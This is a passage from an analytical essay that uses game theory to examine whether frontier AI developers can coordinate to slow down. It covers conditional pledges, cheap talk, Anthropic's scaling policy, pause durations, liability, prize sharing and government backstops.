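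Companies can afford analysts to work out the best response, and they can talk to each other, which the students could not. But the students also decided for themselves and had little at stake, with the average student in Frankfurt taking home between 17 and 22 euros. A chief executive who slows alone may have to explain the lost ground to a board that can dismiss them and to investors who can sell their shares. If that pressure made slowing alone feel worse by 0.5, the cut-off in the running example would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

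Staff can have the opposite effect. If enough researchers would leave a company that carried on to make proceeding worth 0.2 less to each developer, whatever the other did, the cut-off would fall to about 2.5. None of these experiments included a board, shareholders or employees, so they cannot show which pressure is stronger.

The biggest difference between the experiments and AI development is in what the players can learn. The students in Frankfurt and Barcelona saw the true payoff after every round and could adjust, and the students in Cabrales and colleagues' experiment needed dozens of rounds for their choices to stabilize. AI developers may face only a few decisions of this size. If they slow down together, they may never find out how dangerous it would have been to proceed, so they might not be able to tell whether the slowdown prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

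## Can a promise to slow only if rivals do lower the threshold?

In the running example, the developers could slow together from r = 1.5, but they carry on until r = 2.8 because neither wants to slow alone. A conditional promise seems well suited to this problem. Suppose both developers can sign a pledge that takes effect only when both have signed. If one refuses to sign, the other is not bound and carries on. Neither developer slows alone, so joint slowing becomes achievable from r = 1.5.

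If somebody can also force the signatories to keep the pledge, it works at even lower levels of danger. Neither developer can then proceed alone, so the only choice is between slowing together and racing as before. At r = 2, one developer's payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | −1.5 |
| Refuse | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Signing is never worse than refusing, so the developer doesn't have to guess what its rival will do. The same is true whenever r is above 0.8, where slowing together becomes better than racing together. Between 0.8 and 1.5, the pledge needs enforcement, because each signatory would gain by breaking it while the other kept it. Above 1.5, a developer would keep the pledge without enforcement if it trusted its rival to do the same.

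Without an enforcer, monitoring can at least reduce what a developer loses if its rival cheats. If monitoring removed 80 percent of L, the loss from slowing down alone, L would fall from 1 to 0.2 and the cut-off would be (2 + 0.5 + 0.2)/1.25 = 2.16. Removing all of L would lower the cut-off only to 2.

Monitoring helps more if a developer can restart once it detects its rival proceeding. Suppose each developer chooses between proceeding from the start and slowing until it detects the other proceeding. If detection takes a share f of the period, even-odds reasoning gives a cut-off of 0.8 + 2f. With no detection, f is 1 and the cut-off is the usual 2.8. If detection takes 35 percent of the period, the cut-off falls to 1.5. The formula gives lower cut-offs for faster detection, but below 1.5 a developer would gain by cheating near the end, when it would be too late for its rival to respond.

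### Assurance contracts and the waiting problem

Economists call this kind of pledge an assurance contract. People promise to contribute to a shared project but are bound only if enough others promise too. Crowdfunding websites work this way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

An enforceable pledge is most valuable when there are many developers. With five identical developers, the cut-off without a pledge is 4.75, but an enforceable pledge among all five would be worth signing once r reaches 0.5. However, any one of the five can block it.

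A lower quorum can solve this if the danger is high enough. At r = 3, each of the five gets −5 if they all race. If four bind themselves and the fifth keeps racing, the four get −4 each and the fifth gets −1.5. The fifth would get 0 by joining, so it joins. But at r = 1.2, the four would get −2.2 each, which is worse than the −1.4 they would get if all five raced, so they wouldn't bind themselves without the fifth.

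Even with two developers, both refusing to sign is an equilibrium, because one signature alone changes nothing. But this is a weak obstacle to a formal contract. If signing lowered a developer's payoff by 0.05, through legal fees or bad press, the developer would still sign at r = 2 as long as it thought the chance of its rival signing was more than about 3 percent.

A conditional promise with no signing procedure is much weaker than a contract. Two developers that each say "I will slow if you do" can both race forever without breaking their word, because neither ever sees the other slow. Hassabis and Amodei came close to making this kind of promise at Davos. A contract avoids the problem because it takes effect when both have signed, and a developer loses almost nothing by signing first.

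### Can talk help if nobody enforces it?

A developer that plans to proceed at r = 2 still wants its rival to slow, so its unenforced promise to slow is little evidence that it will. But Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) found conditions under which such messages can still prevent a race.

In their model, two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither does, both get 0. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Each country has a cost of arming, c, which only it knows and which is unrelated to the other's cost. Arming alone brings a small advantage, µ. A country whose cost is below µ arms whatever the other does. A country with a higher cost would rather stay unarmed if it were sure that the other would too.

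Suppose d is 10, µ is 0.1 and a country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9. A country then has only about a 1 percent chance of being one that arms whatever its rival does. That chance is enough to make a country with a cost just above 0.1 arm in self-defence, which in turn gives a country with a slightly higher cost a reason to arm. After about two dozen such steps, every country arms. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens if, for every possible cost c, the chance that a country's cost is below c, multiplied by d, is at least c. If low costs are rare enough, the process can stop before every country arms.

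Baliga and Sjöström then let each country call itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. In the equilibrium they construct, countries with high costs of arming say "dove" and stay unarmed if the other says "dove" too. Countries with very low costs also say "dove", to make the other less likely to arm, and then arm anyway. Countries with costs in between say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither arms, but if only one says it, both arm. The in-between countries care most about matching the other's action, so they accept a greater chance of an arms race in return for knowing what the other will do.

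Once the hawks have identified themselves, there is a gap in costs among the doves, and fear cannot spread across it. With the numbers above, the chance that neither country arms rises from zero without talk to about 58 percent with it, or to about 82 percent if µ is 0.01.

Talk can therefore help AI developers if very few of them would carry on knowing that a rival had stopped, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where all of them would. Talk also addresses doubts about a rival's motives, such as how badly it needs revenue, whereas developers in a global game are unsure about a danger they share.

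In this equilibrium, with µ at 0.1, 96 percent of countries send the conciliatory message, "dove", and about a fifth of those arm anyway. The heads of the biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, which fits the model whether or not they all meant it. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval accord of 1935, in which Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, although Hitler did not intend to respect the treaty. But they think both sides may have been sincere when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

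### What developers have proposed and promised

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme under which all frontier developers would pause if one of them found a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when the company would delay its own work. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", which Axios reported in July 2026, urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

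| Instrument | What triggers a slowdown | Who checks | What happens if a rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | One developer's model fails a set of safety tests | Nobody by default; an auditor or regulator in stricter versions | Public pressure, contractual liability or fines, depending on the version |
| Anthropic's policy | A highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or strong safety at all relevant rivals | Mainly Anthropic, with some outside review | The duty to delay may end |
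| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Evaluator pledges | Nothing | The evaluators | They might reveal it, but the pledges set no response |

Coordinated pausing is the closest of these to an assurance contract. It has five steps. First, somebody tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop new biological weapons. Second, if a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Third, the other developers are told and pause their own similar models. Fourth, the model is analysed and its developer adds safety precautions. Fifth, the developers resume once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

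Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause together, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails the auditor's tests, or pause because the law requires it. In the last three, a developer could report evidence that its own model is dangerous without expecting to slow alone. That would weaken one reason not to look for such evidence.

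Pausing whenever any one developer's model fails also makes false alarms more common and missed dangers rarer. Suppose the alarm level is r = 1.5, the true danger is 1 and each developer's reading has an independent error, typically 0.32. A single developer raises a false alarm 6 percent of the time, but at least one of five does so 26 percent of the time. If the true danger is 2, at least one of the five almost always detects it. Alaga and Schuett do not propose an alarm level or define which models count as similar, and when a pause was due, developers could easily disagree about both.

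### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

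The new policy contains two commitments to delay. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models have shown that they can contain the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches their level of safety.

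Suppose two equally advanced developers both adopted this policy. If neither had strong safeguards, neither would have to delay, because neither would have a lead or a safe rival to match. If both had strong safeguards, each would have to match the other's. The policy would therefore help two close rivals keep strong safeguards but would not lead them to adopt them in the first place. It is most useful when one developer is far ahead, which is also when that developer loses least by slowing alone.

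The trigger is hard to check. In the February version, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic has since revised this definition twice. The company must also judge how far ahead it is, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. When it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, it must have at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company.

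A pledge is also less binding if the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic's board can approve changes, and the company issued four revisions between February and July. One commenter on the online post *responsible scaling policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and disputed that the old policy had ever depended on what others did. A rival that remembers the change has reason to wonder whether the new conditions will last. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is not a commitment.

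### Letters, evaluators and the steps of November

Employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", so the letter did not bind their companies. It could still help the companies coordinate, because people from rival labs publicly described the same problem. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The evaluator pledges could reduce f, the share of the period that a developer spends slowing before it learns that its rival has carried on, even though they do not require anyone to slow. If evaluators could expose a breach of a year-long slowdown within a month, f would be about 0.08. This works only if companies let evaluators tell rivals what they find, and a company worried about its secrets might refuse.

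By December, Anthropic had added some steps that did not depend on its rivals. It was delaying its next training run and experimenting with a 14-day wait before it used a new model to improve AI capabilities, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. But safety work could start as soon as the company had approved a model for internal use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

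*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The 14-day wait targets self-acceleration more directly than the release pause does, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. But the wait is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require for much more capable models. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic was planning a policy framework on the pace of development. The framework's terms could show whether the company intends to make further slowing depend on its rivals.

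Anthropic hopes that its example will spread even without a conditional pledge. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often became more interested in the same practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Setting an example may be enough to spread practices that help a company recruit, but it is less likely to be enough to spread a slowdown, because a company that does not slow down gains ground.

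### Competition law

A binding agreement to slow would solve more of the coordination problem than separate promises, but it would also raise the cartel question that OpenAI has put to members of Congress. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust (competition) law as a particular obstacle to coordinated pausing. They suggest that developers could avoid some of the antitrust concerns by having a third party, such as an auditor, relay that a model had failed.

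A law requiring every developer to pause would make a private agreement unnecessary. Business Today reports that Amodei does not think voluntary commitments are enough and wants legally enforceable standards for the whole frontier industry.

### How long could a verified pause last?

Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that even a well-monitored pause becomes harder to sustain over time. In his model, two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, while their computing power keeps growing. One country is six months ahead. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader must find out and respond before the follower catches up.

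At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up through a secret programme. Its computing power doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later makes faster progress. A programme started one year into the pause would take 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would take 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

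Without monitoring, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1 if its rival catches it in time and restarts. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating. But as the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, so monitoring becomes more expensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring would use up each country's entire gain from cooperating.

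| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring is half as expensive | 31.8 |
| Monitoring is twice as expensive | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

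The last row may be the most relevant to AI companies, since close rivals may have similar computing power. The follower in that case is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Such an agreement could start if the price of monitoring were halved.

These dates show only when cooperation is possible, because both countries racing is always an equilibrium too. If the countries also had slightly noisy private readings of the payoffs, they would pause only if pausing were risk-dominant. On Gan's numbers for the main example, pausing would stop being risk-dominant after about 12 months, well before the agreement becomes impossible at 18.9 months.

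Greater danger can make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan also considers a case in which racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to 10.4.

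Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the dates. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short for growth in computing power to matter much. For a pause of several years, a pledge could also limit purchases of computing power. But that limit would increase the loss from slowing alone, because a developer that had stopped buying chips would find it harder to catch up if its rival broke the pledge.

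## Can outside guarantees, liability or shared prizes lower the threshold?

Developers can break, rewrite or leave a pledge. A government could instead promise to step in if the danger became great enough. This promise would matter most if a second developer adds no danger (k = 0), since "always proceed" is then an equilibrium at every level of danger.

Suppose everybody believes that a government will order both developers to stop if the danger is above 20. For simplicity, each developer gets the order whenever its own reading is above 20, and readings can again be off by up to 0.1. A developer that reads 19.9 is free to proceed, but there is a 12.5 percent chance that its rival's reading is above 20 and the rival has to stop. At 19.9, a developer gains 18.4 if both slow and loses 2 if it slows alone, so slowing is worthwhile if its rival is more than 9.8 percent likely to slow. Because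 12.5 percent is above that threshold, the developer slows even without an order.

This first round rules out proceeding at readings above about 19.89, and the second lowers that limit to about 19.78. The limit falls to 10 after about 100 rounds and to 4 after about 250, but it never drops below 3.5, where the possible gain and loss are both 2 and a developer needs even odds. The only cut-off is now 3.5, because the rounds from below already rule out slowing under it. A chief executive who counts $3 trillion of harm would expect the order at a 67 percent chance of disaster, but would slow at 12 percent.

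A rule at 10 or 40 would give the same cut-off of 3.5, but a lower rule makes the prediction easier to believe, because a chain that starts at 5 reaches 4 in about 50 rounds. The rule must also be set at a level that r can reach. For a company that counts only its own possible loss of $1 trillion, r cannot exceed 10 even if disaster is certain, so a rule at 20 would never affect it and the chain could not start.

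### If developers doubt the rule

Now suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the government would apply the rule. If it does, both developers stop, whatever they had chosen. A developer's own choice matters only in the other 10 percent of cases. If its rival stops only when ordered, the rival will proceed in those cases, so the developer does best to proceed too. The government would still end most races above 20, but even slight shared doubt about whether it will act makes "always proceed" an equilibrium again, so the rule may no longer influence anyone below 20.

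Penalizing developers for proceeding until the order came would solve this. If the chance of enforcement is 90 percent, a penalty of more than 0.22 makes slowing the better choice when r is above 20, whatever the rival does. If the chance is 50 percent, the penalty has to exceed 2, or $200 billion for the company in the example. Doubt about enforcement also matters less if the government decides on each developer separately. A developer that escapes the order might then have a rival that is bound by it, and at r = 20 a 10 percent chance of this is enough to make the developer slow down.

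### Lessons from bank runs

The best-known use of this reasoning is in banking. *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) studies depositors who each have a slightly noisy private signal of how well their bank's long-term investment will do. Patient depositors would rather wait for the investment to pay off, unless so many others withdraw early that nothing will be left.

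In Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs, everyone withdraws if the outlook is bad enough. The model also needs a range of outlooks so good that no patient depositor would withdraw. They assume that in this range the investment pays off early, or an outside buyer would take over the bank and pay its debts. The range can be tiny, and its exact form does not affect the probability of a run. The buyer could be a private investor, but they concede that this is less plausible if the bank represents the whole world economy and nobody has money to spare. Few private investors could afford to buy out every frontier AI developer, so a government is the more natural guarantor in an AI race.

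Without such a region, their model has several equilibria, although they report that several criteria for choosing between them favour the same one. Alexander Zimper (2006) found that in a two-player bank-run model, the probability of a panic is unique only if some depositors would never run.

A bank insures its depositors against needing money early by promising them more than it would get by selling the investment early. This makes runs more likely. Suppose a quarter of depositors need their money early, and the investment doubles in value if it succeeds and becomes worthless if it fails. Suppose also that depositors care only about their average return, although in Goldstein and Pauzner's model they also dislike risk. If the bank pays $1 per dollar withdrawn early, the depositors who can wait will run when the chance of success is below 50 percent. If it pays $1.10, Goldstein and Pauzner's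 formula implies that they run below 80 percent, although they would all wait above 57 percent if they trusted each other to do so.

A government guarantee has a similar side effect. *Government Guarantees and Financial Stability* (Allen, Carletti and colleagues, 2018) finds that guarantees are worthwhile overall because they lead banks to provide more of this insurance, but that this sometimes makes runs more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, a guarantee makes a run less likely if banks behave as before, but it also leads them to take more risk. AI developers that trusted a government to stop everyone in time might likewise invest more in the race. If this raised the lone-slowdown loss from 1 to 1.5, the cut-off with the backstop would rise from 3.5 to 4.

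### Paying developers to take the risk

An insurer could instead compensate a developer that slows alone. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) analyses such a scheme for people deciding whether to adopt something that is useful only if others adopt it too. If coordination fails, the insurer pays an insured adopter slightly more than adopting cost them. In the only equilibrium, everyone adopts and nobody buys the insurance.

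In the running example with k = 0.25 and r = 2, a policy could cost 0.1 and pay 1.7 to a developer that slows alone. Buying the policy and slowing is then better than proceeding, by 0.4 if the rival slows and by 0.1 if the rival proceeds, so neither developer proceeds. But if neither proceeds, neither needs the insurance, so both slow without buying it. The scheme depends on everyone believing that the insurer could pay $170 billion in this example.

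*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) explains why a subsidy can be much smaller when players have private, noisy information. Without that noise, several equilibria can exist, and a planner who wants to guarantee success has to make slowing the best choice for at least one developer whatever the other does. At r = 2.5, this means paying one developer 1.375. With private noise, the developers already slow at r = 2.8, and paying each about 0.19 lowers the cut-off to 2.5, because the planner only has to change what a developer does when it sees even odds that the other will slow.

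### When the catastrophe drops out

David Tan released *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Its two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays an investment of I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each player loses D. The payoffs are:

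Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following once V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. For example, if π is 80 percent, I is 10 and the winner takes everything (S = 0), the thresholds are:

| Value of the AI above which | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
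| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| The two players together expect to gain | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". If V is 30 and D is 100, the leader expects −6 and the follower −20, so each player wants to lead, although both would get 0 if nobody deployed. A larger D widens the region because it raises the value the AI needs to justify the risk but doesn't change the value at which players deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a player that holds back expects to survive, so the damage from war stays in the comparison and deters a first strike.

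In the running example, the danger also cancels out of the developer's choice when k = 0 and the rival proceeds, but it counts in full if the rival slows. Tan's comparison leaves out the case where the rival slows, because he assumes that the race is already under way and that somebody will deploy. Even a small chance that the rival will slow makes the danger affect the choice again. If a developer puts that chance at 10 percent, it does better to slow once r is above 19.5.

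The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose each player thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With D = 100, each would want to lead even if the AI were worth nothing, to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A larger catastrophe strengthens this motive, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". A player that thought its own AI was less safe than its rival's would hold back until V reached 28.6.

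Waiting would reduce the risk if the rival deployed a year later, after safety research had raised the chance of a safe outcome to 84 percent. The threshold would then rise from 12.5 to 17.5 with D = 100, or to 22.5 with D = 200. Tan's result is therefore better read as describing the last moments of a race between equally careful rivals than as a reason to think that danger never affects how fast developers go.

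### Liability and shared prizes

Tan's first remedy is liability. A developer would have to post a deposit before deployment, because there may be nobody to pay after a catastrophe. It would forfeit the deposit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, however, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. The deposit must then be 2D, or 200 in the example, to delay deployment until the two players together expect to gain from it.

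Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help: posting 50 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 25. His written description of the scheme is stricter than his formula, because in the description the developer forfeits the money whether or not a disaster follows. Under that rule, the required sum falls from 200 to 40.

Tan's second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute exceptional profits from AI. Giving the follower 10 percent raises the threshold only from 12.5 to 15.6, while giving it 40 percent raises the threshold to the joint optimum of 62.5. With an equal split, nobody gains by deploying first. Tan recommends combining prize sharing with monitoring, because monitoring can slow a race while the rivals are far from success but may speed it up when one sees that the other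 is about to win.

In the running example, liability can create the dominance region that the threshold depends on, while a modest shared prize can move the threshold but cannot create that region by itself. Suppose k = 0 and each developer that proceeds must pay a tenth of r. Slowing is then dominant above r = 20, so liability replaces the backstop, and the cut-off falls to about 2.9. Suppose instead that a developer that proceeds alone pays 0.5 to the one that slowed. This reduces both g and L by 0.5, and with k = 0.25 it lowers the cut-off from 2.8 to 2. But if k = 0, "always proceed" remains an equilibrium unless the payment is more than 2.

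### How much of the race is about the prize?

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts numbers on both motives. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan compares three regimes:

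| Regime | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two bear the rest. Splitting the prize equally would remove the competition, and making each lab fully liable to the others would make it count all the danger it adds. In Gan's main case, removing the competition alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, while full liability alone lowers it to 33 percent.

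The contest therefore accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes it second. The order matters because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

The ranking also depends on how dangerous the race is. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, liability would slow the labs more than prize sharing would. They would spend 3.1 percent of their computing power on capability research under full liability, and 5.2 percent if they shared the prize.

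These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements of real labs. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to match, so the contest's large role follows partly from his assumptions.

In his other checks, the pattern is much the same with a takeoff of 36 months. When he varies the assumptions one at a time, he closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap by removing the contest first. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the risk from racing would fall to 49 percent. However, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. The case for delay also depends on safety research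 making later models safer. Without that, delay only prolongs exposure to danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs.

Open source removes both forces in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to the danger of one shared frontier. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the running example, this would set g and L to 0 and lower the cut-off from 2.8 to 1.6. But Gan notes that in practice labs release findings late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Partial openness might therefore speed up competitors without removing the contest.

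### Who could order a stop?

Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, as Gan describes it, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each promise internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is not a backstop of the kind described here. It has no penalties and does not limit speed. According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law, but such a law would still let each company choose its pace.

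Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but in Gan's model faster racing offsets part of the benefit. If every lab raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace.

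The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. That is at most $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in revenue. If proceeding is worth $100 billion, the running example's cut-off would fall by only about 0.05 even if every developer that proceeded were sure to be fined $3 billion. Losing the European market would lower the cut-off more, from 2.8 to about 2.5 if that market provided a fifth of the benefit of proceeding. But a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could still use it elsewhere for its own research, where self-acceleration happens.

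A government may not have to reach every developer. With two developers and k = 0, a credible order that binds only one above r = 20 starts the chain, because the other then prefers to slow as well. With five developers, the order would have to bind four, since two unbound developers could each keep racing because the other did. Partial coverage helps less in Gan's model. If one of his three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.
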